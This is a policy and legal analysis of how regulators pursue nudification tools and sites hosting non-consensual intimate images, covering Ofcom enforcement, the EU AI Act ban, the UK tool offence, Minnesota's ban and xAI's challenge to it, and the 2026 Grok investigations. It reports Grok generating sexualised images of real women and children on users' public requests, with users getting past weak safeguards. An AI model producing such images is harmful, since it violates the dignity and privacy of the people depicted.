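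4chan faced a penalty of up to £800 a day for its three breaches, on top of a £520,000 fine. By June it had changed nothing and was suing in the United States instead, according to RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026). A daily penalty of that size is unlikely to influence a company that doesn't intend to pay the main fine.

The House of Lords voted for a much higher penalty for intimate images, £39,000 a day per account, but the government removed it from the Crime and Policing Bill. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer who has led much of the campaign on these images, said she was disappointed and would like to return to the idea once there was more information on how often Ofcom used its existing power. A penalty of that size could get a large platform's attention, but it would make no difference to a forum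 with no known owner, from which even a smaller fine can't be collected.

### Collecting a fine abroad

If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment for an unpaid fine and send bailiffs to seize them. If it has none, Ofcom has to find out who owns the company and where its money is, deliver the court papers to an identifiable person, and persuade a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) says that this often requires help from foreign law enforcement agencies and private specialists. Some providers have deliberately set up in places that require companies to reveal very little about their owners.

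Katten suggests that Ofcom could ask foreign courts to recognise a judgment under the 2019 Hague Convention. I doubt this would work for most fines. The convention covers civil and commercial matters but not administrative ones, and a regulator's penalty looks administrative even after a court has turned it into a debt. The United States also has not ratified the convention, and American courts, like English ones, traditionally refuse to collect another government's penalties.

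Ofcom has started work on recovering all the overdue fines. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, since most of the early fines were against small overseas services.

### Cutting a site off from money and visitors

Business disruption measures are court orders against the firms that a site depends on. They do not require anything from the site itself, which makes them the most promising power against a provider that never answers. There are two main kinds:

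1. A service restriction order, under section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), requires firms such as payment processors and advertising networks to stop supplying the site.
2. An access restriction order, under section 146, requires internet providers or app stores to stop people in the UK from reaching it. Ofcom has to show that a service restriction order was not enough to prevent significant harm to people in the UK, or would probably not be.

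Ofcom can ask a court for interim service restriction orders and interim access restriction orders before it finishes an investigation. It still has to show that the provider is probably breaking the law. Griffiths says this takes about as much evidence as getting a full order.

An English court can enforce such an order easily against British Telecom, and fairly easily against a card company with a London office. But an advertising network or cryptocurrency exchange with no business in Britain may ignore the court just as the forum ignored Ofcom.

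Ofcom seems to have come closest to a court block in the case of a suicide forum with a US provider, the first service it investigated under the Act. According to the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, the forum began blocking British visitors in July 2025 and Ofcom scaled back its investigation, then gave it priority again after bereaved families raised concerns and new evidence emerged. The forum's block was unreliable, and registered British users could still log in without a VPN. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 and said it was preparing to go to court.

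The forum then closed the gap in its block. In July Ofcom (2026) announced that it no longer had legal grounds to ask for an order, because the Act requires an ongoing breach and the unpaid fine alone was not enough. Ofcom had considered seeking an order that would take effect automatically if the forum lifted its block, but the Act does not allow one. It could only monitor the forum and encourage voluntary steps. Major search engines had removed links to the site, and Ofcom told internet providers that its rules did not stop them from adding suicide material to their content filters.

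Griffiths has since told the Lords committee that Ofcom would like to be able to seek orders against a site that has stopped breaking the law but could easily start again, and against one that has not paid its fine. Ofcom also wants a lower threshold for interim orders, and "dynamic" orders that it could extend to copies of a site without going back to court. The committee might also consider letting Ofcom give providers urgent instructions directly, although a provider that ignores fines would probably ignore those too.

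Blocking a mainstream platform would be much harder to justify. During the Grok investigation, Ofcom officials said they would have to clear a "high bar" before asking a court to block X (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*).

### When a site blocks British visitors

Many of these cases end with the site geoblocking the United Kingdom. Undress.cc did so shortly after Ofcom opened its investigation, and Ofcom (2026) reported that fapello.com did the same. Howse (2026) reported that seven other services with material about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or graphic violence also blocked the UK after Ofcom began checking them. Ofcom accepts a geoblock as an alternative to making a service safe for British users.

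A geoblock is a good result if the aim is to protect people in Britain from what they might see. A pornography site that children in Britain cannot open does not need to check their ages. Geoblocking a nudification site should also discourage some casual users, who would otherwise need only a photograph and a few minutes to make an image.

If the forum blocks UK visitors, the woman in Manchester gains less, because people abroad can still see her picture. The operator keeps the rest of its audience and income. She also needs a VPN to check whether the picture is still there, save evidence, or find the exact address for a removal request.

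Ofcom would probably have to stop at that point, because neither it nor a British court can use business disruption measures to shut a site worldwide. An American court can do more if the forum's domain name is registered through an American company, as one did when it authorised the seizure of CFAKE.com. After a seizure, the domain name no longer leads to the site from any country, although the operator can move the files to a new domain.

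### The images that stay online

In 2025 Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline reported 20,841 images for removal on behalf of people who had contacted it that year, and another 4,165 for older cases, according to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*. More than 94% of them have been taken down, up from the 90.9% that SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2024* gives for the year before. That would still leave as many as 1,500 images online.

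These figures look much better than those of Li and colleagues, who found that hosts had removed 4% of addresses within 48 hours of a copyright notice, but the helpline's rate has no time limit. Its staff can keep asking for months, and many platforms presumably know and trust them. The rate also covers only images that someone has found and reported. General pornography sites made up 26.8% of the places where images had been shared, the largest share, and Mortimer notes that pictures there often spread across several platforms and need repeated reports.

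Almost all of this concerns real images. The helpline recorded 63 reports of people sharing synthetic ones in 2025, up from 58, and Mortimer thinks the true number is much higher because victims often do not know the images exist.

The helpline says the remaining images are still online because platforms, mostly overseas, refuse to remove them. It has asked for a way to hide these images from people in Britain even if the platform does nothing, as already happens with images of child abuse. According to the Scottish college NESCol, the helpline complains in its campaign that British law does not give internet providers the power to block the images.

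### A register of intimate images

In March 2025 Parliament's Women and Equalities Committee proposed a register of non-consensual intimate images, which would let internet providers block access to those that foreign sites refused to take down. The government rejected the proposal in May.

Baroness Owen and the helpline then pursued the idea through amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill and reached an agreement with the government in April 2026. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers must designate a register that gives internet companies information about these images. The government's summary mentions the Revenge Porn Helpline as a possible operator. After an evaluation, ministers may make further rules, including one requiring companies to share their hashes with the register.

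The government has accepted the register, but its summary mentions no duty on internet providers to block anything. Providers could not block the images using hashes alone, because encryption hides the pictures that pass through their networks. They would need a list of websites, like the list of addresses that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, keeps for images of child abuse. The register should therefore help most with platforms willing to check it, whereas the committee was mainly worried about sites that refuse to cooperate.

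The same Act contains the 48-hour removal rule that Keir Starmer announced in February. Parliament had therefore enacted the rule by the end of April, although ComplexDiscovery reported in May that it had not. In October 2026 Ofcom had not yet consulted on how the rule would work, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running guide by the law firm Reed Smith.

### Australia's powers

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order the removal of a specific image, while Ofcom mainly enforces duties about how a service operates. The Australian regulator is therefore more useful to an individual victim. Punishing a foreign company is no easier, though, because the regulator still has to ask a court for a civil penalty and then collect the money.

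The Commissioner has some quicker powers over the worst material that do not need a court's approval. If removal notices have failed, it can order search engines to remove links to material such as child abuse or terrorist content, and app stores to remove apps that provide access to it. It can also order internet providers to block material showing extreme violence, such as murder or torture, for up to three months. None of these powers covers an ordinary intimate image of an adult, real or synthetic. An Australian woman whose picture is on a foreign forum that ignores the Commissioner is therefore in much the same position as the woman in Manchester.

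A change in the company behind a service can cause trouble for both regulators. In 2023 the Commissioner fined X A$610,500 for failing to properly answer questions about child abuse material. X argued that the questions had gone to Twitter Inc., which had ceased to exist in a merger, but the Federal Court rejected this. In the 8579 LLC case, two of the sites Ofcom was investigating apparently passed to a company called Reply Buzzer before Ofcom reached a provisional decision, so it made no final findings about them, as Antoniou (2026) explains in *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement with two further age-assurance fines*. Ofcom later investigated Reply Buzzer separately.

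### Should internet providers block these sites?

Opponents of blocking point out that it is easy to evade, because visitors can use a VPN and an operator can move to a new address within hours. Dynamic orders would help with copies of a site but not with VPNs.

Supporters can reply that a block, like a geoblock, would still prevent most accidental viewing by the victim's colleagues and neighbours. The site would also lose some of its British audience and the advertising income that comes with it.

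The more serious objection is overblocking. Because of encryption, an internet provider can usually see which website someone is visiting but not which page, so it has to block the whole site to hide one picture. More selective methods can also disrupt other uses of a site. In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation put a Wikipedia page on its blocklist because of an old album cover showing a naked girl. Several British internet providers sent their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few shared filters, which made it hard for Wikipedia to tell users apart and stopped many of them from editing unrelated articles. The foundation took the page off the list after a few days.

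Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, worries about giving Ofcom wider powers in general. The government estimated that the Act covers 100,000 providers worldwide, and some of these are forums run by volunteers. Smith argues that companies and their users need to be able to predict what the law requires, because a company's attempts to comply affect what its users are allowed to say.

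This concern applies to some of Ofcom's proposals more than others. A standby order against a site that already blocks British visitors would have almost no effect on lawful readers, because it would apply only if the site lifted the block. An order based only on an unpaid fine is harder to defend, because it could cut off adults in Britain from lawful material on a site that has since added proper age checks and now operates legally.

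The case for blocking is strongest for sites devoted to non-consensual images, such as the defunct MrDeepFakes, because blocking them removes little lawful content. A judge should still approve the order, and the operator and users should be able to challenge it. If the Manchester picture is one post on a forum with thousands of ordinary conversations, blocking the forum would be disproportionate, and removing the page from search results for the woman's name would be a better way to limit the harm.

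## Reaching the makers of nudification tools

Even if a court blocks the forum, the Hong Kong company whose tool produced the Manchester picture can keep selling to other people. Most laws on intimate images barely apply to such a company. Its customer in Dublin chose the photograph and ordered the nude, and is therefore the creator. The company sent the image only to that customer, which may not count as publishing it, and its website may not display anything that the woman could ask it to remove.

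A prosecutor could treat the company as an accomplice, but would generally have to prove that its managers knew what customers were doing with the tool. That might be easy if they advertised it as a way to undress women without their knowledge. But the company can be an accomplice only if its customers commit a crime, and making a synthetic intimate image is not a crime in Ireland.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) explains that removal rules help only after somebody has seen the image, and criminal laws only if police can identify the offender and bring him to court. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told Minnesota's legislators that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. Three women who testified knew that a man they trusted had used photographs of them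 and dozens of other women to make sexual deepfakes. But Minnesota's criminal law punishes people who share such images, so knowing his name was of limited use unless prosecutors could show that he had shared them.

### Laws aimed at the tool

Several governments have therefore made rules for the software itself.

| Law | Start date | Makers abroad | Link to the country | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
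| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 December 2026 | Covered | Supplying the system for use in the EU, paid or free | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| England and Wales, tool offence | 29 June 2026 | British nationals and UK-registered bodies covered; others less certain | No definition of local supply | 3 years in prison |
| Minnesota's ban | 1 August 2026; on hold since 2 October | No exception for them | Letting "a user" reach the tool | $500,000 for each access, download or use |
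| Australian industry standard | December 2024 | Covered | Providing the service to people in Australia | A$49.5 million |

The European ban is part of a law meant to simplify the AI Act. The European Commission had not proposed the ban, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council of the EU and the European Parliament each added a version, and they reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, followed on 8 July. The ban took effect on 2 December and also covers tools that were already on sale.

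It forbids companies to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. Because the ban includes images of intimate parts, it covers a picture of a woman standing naked, which the EU's directive on violence against women may not cover. Cuatrecasas adds that the ban does not apply to an edit that exposes no more of the body than the original and leaves the nature of any sexual activity unchanged.

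A tool does not have to be designed for nudification to fall under the EU ban. When negotiators reached their deal, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reported that the ban would also cover systems placed on the market without reasonable safety measures. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) likewise says the ban extends beyond purpose-built systems.

Under the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026), the Act applies to providers who place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. The Hong Kong company did that when it accepted customers in Dublin. The ban probably does not cover the customer, because the Act generally excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

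*Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act's banned practices, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities may not be ready to impose it, since Soares (2026) reported in June that many still lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban. By early December, the ban had been in effect for only a few days.

### The British offence and its reach abroad

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for use in generating purported intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the seller made or supplied it for that use, so the prosecutor does not have to prove what the seller privately intended. A disclaimer is therefore unlikely to help. Sellers have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable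 steps to prevent people from using the tool without consent. Directors who agreed to the offence are guilty along with the company.

Ministers have not yet brought into force the schedule that lets English courts try some sharing offences committed abroad, but the schedule already lists the tool offence. A British citizen who runs a nudification website from Thailand can be prosecuted in England. So can a company registered in the United Kingdom whose staff and servers are all elsewhere, which is useful against businesses that register in Britain to get a respectable address.

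The Hong Kong company is neither British nor registered in Britain, so English prosecutors would have to argue that it supplied the tool in England. That argument is plausible if a customer in Leeds paid for the tool, but much less plausible for the Manchester picture, which a customer in Dublin ordered.

The three-year maximum sentence just meets the threshold in the UK–US agreement on electronic evidence, so English police can order an American company to produce a toolmaker's messages, though not those of someone who only made or shared an image. The sentence is also long enough for extradition, but the other country usually needs an equivalent offence, and American federal law has no specific offence of supplying a nudification tool.

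### Minnesota and Australia

Minnesota's law, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, is the broadest of the four. It forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" images with it. Nudifying means showing an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it was that person's. The law also bans anyone from advertising such a service. Tools that require real technical or artistic skill from the user are exempt. Victims can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages.

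The Minnesota Legislature gave courts jurisdiction over these suits if either side lives in the state, so a woman in Minneapolis could in principle sue a company in Hong Kong. The US Constitution would still require the company to have some connection with Minnesota. The nudification ban refers to "a user" without saying where the user must be, which could be a problem in court. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court stopped Minnesota from enforcing a drug-price law that affected sales "wholly outside of Minnesota". A judge would probably read the ban as limited to cases with a user or victim in the state.

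Minnesota was the first state to ban access to nudification technology outright, though MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)* notes that Texas and California already had laws aimed at operators of such services.

Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has relied on an industry standard about child abuse and terrorist material, which applies to foreign services that people in Australia use. In September 2025 the Commissioner formally warned a British company whose nudification sites had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. In November the company withdrew three sites from Australia but kept them open elsewhere. The standard does not directly protect adults, but shutting out Australian customers also stops them from using the sites to make images of adults. The Australian government has also announced plans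 to make platforms restrict access to nudification tools.

### The lawsuit over Minnesota's ban

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It argued that the law restricts free speech and that xAI's own rules already forbid users to nudify real people. One of its examples was a picture of bare-chested male politicians. According to News From The States, xAI argues in its complaint that each man's breast is an "intimate part" and that Minnesota has therefore banned political jokes.

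The company also objected that it could be liable without knowing what a user had done (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). TechSpot reports xAI's calculation that 100,000 images could cost a business $50 billion. That figure assumes the maximum penalty for every image. A court could impose much less, but a company cannot plan on a judge being lenient.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that the state was regulating a tool, not speech, much as a government can ban the sale of lock picks without restricting what people read. It argued that satire is safe because nobody would take it for fact. But the legal test is whether viewers would believe the body part belongs to the politician, and they might believe that even in an absurd scene. The office also argued that people could still make the same joke in Photoshop. That is true, but a skilled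 forger can use the same exemption to make a fake that harms a private person just as much.

The state has a better argument about proportion. To strike down a whole law on free speech grounds, a court normally has to find that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. The complaint reports that in 2026 xAI suspended 50,000 accounts and sent over 70,000 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but it gives no comparable figure for the lawful pictures that the ban would prevent.

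No court has yet decided that question. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his reasoning that if xAI "genuinely feared irreparable harm", it would have sued sooner. The US Justice Department had taken no side on the injunction but warned in a filed statement that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Frank then refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, according to *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (Miller, 2026).

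On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, paused Minnesota's AI nudification ban, which the lower-court judge had refused to do (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026).

MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the whole law as on hold. But according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI had asked for an order preventing enforcement "against XAI". If the court granted only that request, Minnesota could still enforce the ban against small nudification websites, which are less likely to hire lawyers.

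The law had some effect before the appeal. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok had changed in the state before Frank's September ruling. A large American company took the threat of a penalty seriously even while fighting the law.

### Actions against makers

On 20 May 2026, the day after the American removal deadline, the FTC sent warning letters to twelve companies that offer nudification tools. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not ban these tools, so the agency relied on the rule that a service is a covered platform if its regular business includes making non-consensual intimate images available. In the letter, which the FTC (2026) published without the recipients' names, staff say they have reason to believe that the company is a covered platform and has no process for requesting removal. They ask for a reply within 48 hours.

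This theory works well against a site with a public gallery of its customers' images, but it is weak against one that shows each image only to the customer who ordered it. The FTC could argue that the site "makes available" the image to that customer, but the victim would have no way to find it and nothing public to report. Even a company that fully complied with its letter could add a removal form and keep selling the tool. The letters were warnings, not formal findings, and the FTC does not seem to have announced a penalty against any of the twelve.

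In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of sixteen of the most visited nudification sites, seeking to shut the sites down. They had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year. He relied on California's unfair competition law, which lets public lawyers sue over business practices that break other laws, including those on child abuse images and non-consensual pornography. The defendants included companies in Britain and Estonia. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one American company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business.

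Ten out of sixteen is a good result for a city government. But a site that is unavailable in California may be open everywhere else, and the only settlement announced by then was with an American company.

In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK in Hong Kong to stop the company from advertising nudification apps on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its advertising review. Suing in Hong Kong made sense because a court there can enforce an order against a local company without foreign help. But the claim was about Meta's advertising rules, so even if Meta won completely, the company could still sell its apps elsewhere. No judgment appears to have been published.

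In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3, a company in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italian users' data through its nudification app. EU data protection law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and a photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data even before anyone alters it. The authority could therefore act without a special law on nudification. But its order was provisional and limited to Italy. No fine seems to have followed, and Italy would have had difficulty collecting one.

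### A business with American suppliers

Gibson and other computer scientists examined 20 popular nudification websites in 2024. They recorded what each site offered, how it described itself and how customers could pay. Most sites explicitly targeted women, and payment options included bank cards and cryptocurrency. The study looked closely at a small number of easy-to-find sites, so it provides little evidence about private groups or paid bots in messaging apps.

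In July 2025 Indicator published a larger survey of 85 sites. Using commercial services that estimate web traffic and detect the technology behind a page, it found:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average visitors a month, over six months | 18.5 million |
| Sites using Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery | 62 of 85 |
| Sites letting customers sign in through Google | 54 of 85 |
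| Estimated revenue of 18 sites over six months | $2.6 million to $18.4 million |

The supplier figures are more reliable than the revenue figures. The upper revenue estimate is seven times the lower one because Indicator had to guess how many visitors paid and how much. The widely quoted figure of $36 million a year comes from roughly doubling the upper estimate. Sales through messaging apps would add to that total.

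App stores may account for much more money. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could produce nude or sexualised images, with some in both. Together they had about 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Many of the apps also offered ordinary photo or video effects, and the totals cover all uses, so nobody knows how much came from nudification. Apple and Google removed or suspended dozens of the apps after the watchdog and journalists contacted them.

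### Should authorities go after the suppliers?

The reasons for pressuring suppliers are mostly practical. A prosecutor might spend a year finding out who owns a website, whereas its hosting company already has a legal department and an office in Seattle or San Francisco. One supplier may serve dozens of sites, has far more to lose than they do, and could drop them at very little cost.

Some evidence suggests that cutting off a site's services can work. MrDeepFakes, for years the largest site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025. Its operators said in a farewell notice that an important service provider had permanently withdrawn and that the site had lost data. Police in several countries had never managed to close it. But nobody has confirmed why the provider left, and the operators may have had other reasons to stop, since journalists were identifying people behind the site at about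 the same time.

Payment companies have had a similar effect. In May 2025, a large website for sharing AI image models banned those that imitate real people, partly under pressure from its card processors. Researchers at Oxford had just counted almost 35,000 such models online, 96% of which depicted women, and most were on that site. 404 Media later found that users had copied over 5,000 of the banned models to another host. That is far fewer than the original number, which suggests that the ban reduced supply, although there may be other copies where reporters did not look.

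Operators of nudification sites also hide from their suppliers. Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, reported in 2024 that one network disguised card payments as purchases from unrelated online shops. Meta has described advertisers who open new accounts and change web addresses after it blocks them. Similarly, copies of the DeepNude app appeared within weeks of its withdrawal in 2019. These are individual cases, and researchers do not seem to have tracked a large group of closed sites to find out how many returned and whether their customers did too.

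Without that research it is hard to say how much a closure achieves. A site that returns under a new name has to rebuild its search ranking and persuade customers to trust it with their money. It could lose a lot of business even if it is only offline for a week, though a determined user will still find another site.

The more principled objection is that a hosting company or card network should not decide what is legal. Payment companies have often cut off sex workers and lawful pornography because it was easier than checking them. California has partly answered this objection. Since January 2026, its law has presumed that a supplier is knowingly helping a deepfake pornography service if it keeps supplying the service for 30 days after receiving evidence of what the service does. The supplier can use that time to ask questions and does not have to guess which customers are breaking the law.

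Pursuing makers is still worthwhile when they live where courts can reach them, because an injunction or a prison sentence can stop them from opening another site. For the Hong Kong company, I would start with its suppliers. The EU ban now gives a regulator in Dublin clear grounds to tell a host or card company that the service is illegal, which was harder when the customer's conduct was lawful in Ireland.

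### General-purpose and open-weight models

All these laws are easiest to apply to a website that exists to undress people. Many ordinary image generators can produce the same pictures if their safeguards fail. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, are harder still to control. The likely results for five kinds of product are:

| Product | England and Wales | EU | Minnesota, if the ban returns |
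|---|---|---|---|
| Website advertised for undressing people | Offence | Banned | Banned |
| General image service whose strong safeguards a user evades | Probably no offence | Probably allowed | Banned, unless evading them took real skill |
| General image service with weak safeguards | Depends on what a reasonable person would think it was for | Probably banned | Banned |
| General open-weight model | Probably no offence | Unclear | Depends on the skill needed |
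| Open-weight model adapted to produce nudes | Probably an offence | Unclear until someone builds a service around it | Depends on the skill needed |

In England, whether the offence covers a tool depends on what the tool is for. Hanson and Levitt (2026), the ministers who explained the offence to the House of Lords, described it as a ban on nudification tools, and a reasonable person would not usually call a general image generator one. This protects ordinary developers, but it could also protect a company that is careless about how people use its product. The EU deals with carelessness better by requiring reasonable safety measures, although companies will not know what counts as reasonable until regulators or courts have decided some cases.

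Minnesota's approach is the hardest on general services, since a company with excellent safeguards is still liable if one user gets past them. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group that studies automated systems, opposed that kind of liability when the EU was writing its ban. It argued that providers should not be liable for what other people do by evading safeguards, as long as the providers take proper precautions and their systems do not explicitly facilitate these images. That exemption is fair to a developer who has no practical way to stop every misuse, but it should not excuse one who learns of a common method of evasion and leaves it working for months.

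That distinction is harder to draw for open-weight models. A company that runs its own service can see what users ask for and change the software quickly, but a developer who has published a model can do neither. The developer therefore has to take precautions before release, for example by leaving sexual images out of the training data. Other people can later train the model further so that it produces such images. The EU ban applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model on its own as one component of a system. Someone who adds an interface and offers the result to the public is clearly covered, but it is less clear whether someone who uploads only the model is.

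The British offence is better suited to that person, because it covers "adapting" a thing, and a thing can include information in electronic form. It also gives websites that store other people's models a reason to act, since a site that did not know a user had uploaded a nudification tool has a defence only if it removes the tool promptly once it finds out. Australia has begun to apply similar pressure. After discussions with its regulator, a large model-hosting site began to require uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse, though only for child abuse and terrorist material.

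None of this affects an adapted model that somebody has already downloaded. That person can run it at home and make images without a host, payment company or internet connection, so there is no supplier to cut off. Only a law against making the images would still apply, in countries that have one, and the police would first have to find out that the person had made them.

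## Several regulators against one company: Grok in 2026

Regulators knew which companies were responsible for Grok and did not have to trace an anonymous developer. Elon Musk's company xAI ran the image generator, and the social network X, which belongs to the same group, published the pictures. Users requested them publicly from their own accounts, so regulators could see much of the evidence on the site. The regulators still had to work out which of them could act, against which company and under which law.

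### How users undressed people with Grok

In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women with requests to Grok such as "put her in a bikini". Grok's account posted the altered picture underneath, where the woman and her followers could see it. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the users worked from ordinary photographs that people had put online, and their targets included celebrities and politicians. On 7 January, Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and of minors.

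Three organisations tried to measure the volume.

| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a European non-profit | 25 December to 1 January | Examined about 20,000 images from Grok's account | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women |
| The New York Times | Nine days from 31 December | Classified a sample with software and human checks | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, out of 4.4 million images |
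| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Eleven days from 29 December | Classified a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million | About 3 million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them of children |

The Center is a campaign group that X once sued, but its result is fairly close to the newspaper's. It put the sexualised share at about 65%, compared with the newspaper's 41%, partly because it counted men and children as well as women. It did not look at what users had asked for, so its total probably includes some images of invented people and some of performers who wanted pictures of themselves.

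The figure for children is less certain. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But the Center's number is an estimate, not a minimum. It is based on roughly a hundred pictures in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. The Center's category of sexualised images is also wider than most legal definitions of abuse material.

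The law is difficult to apply to the pictures of adults because many showed them in bikinis or underwear, and countries disagree about whether such pictures are intimate.

### Who acted, and under which law

| Authority | Law | First formal step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia's communications ministry | Rules on online services | Blocked Grok, 10 January | Lifted the block on conditions, 1 February |
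| Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Blocked Grok, 11 January | Lifted the block, 23 January |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Opened an investigation, 12 January | Open, no findings |
| California's attorney general | State law | Opened an investigation, 14 January | Demanded on 16 January that xAI stop |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened proceedings, 26 January | Undecided |
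| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Searched X's Paris offices, 3 February | Investigating judges in charge since May |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | EU data protection law | Notified X of an inquiry, 16 February | No announced decision |
| Virginia and Oregon | State law | Sued SpaceX and X Corp., 23 November | Before the courts |

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X met the deadline, according to the Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026), and Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled.

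Ofcom's investigation covers X but not xAI. Ofcom explained in February that it could not use the Online Safety Act to investigate how the separate Grok app and website create illegal images, because someone who makes an image alone there is neither sharing it with other users nor searching for it. It could only consider whether the service needed age checks for pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, can investigate the creation of these images because altering a woman's photograph involves processing her personal data, whether or not the result is shared. Its investigation, which began on 3 February, covers both companies.

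The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Large platforms must also send the Commission a special risk report before they launch a feature with a critical impact on those risks, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). A breach of this duty may be the easiest to establish, because it depends only on whether X sent an adequate report before the launch. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

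The Commission could order changes while the case continues, or accept binding promises from X (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). On 3 December Vergnolle was still waiting for an outcome. According to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), the Commission had by then fined X only once under the Act, imposing €120 million in late 2025 over the blue checkmarks on users' accounts after a two-year investigation. If the Grok case takes as long, it will end in early 2028.

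The Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data in this way, built in enough protection and assessed the risks beforehand. It leads the inquiry for the whole EU because X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X in Europe, is in Dublin. A woman in Lyon can complain to the French regulator, but the decision about X will come mainly from Ireland.

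### The criminal case in Paris

French prosecutors were already investigating X over its algorithms when the Grok images appeared, and added them to the case in January. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, reports that X denied any wrongdoing and called the search "staged".

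French authorities could search the offices without foreign help because the offices are in France, but they needed help to question people in the United States. In April the US Justice Department refused several French requests and described the case as a politically motivated attempt to regulate an American company, according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026). Musk did not attend the interview.

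On 7 May the prosecutors announced that investigating judges would take over. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, the stage at which a suspect becomes a party to the case. The judges can do this by issuing a warrant if the suspects do not appear, as Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains. In late August Johanna Brousse, a Paris vice-prosecutor, was still calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

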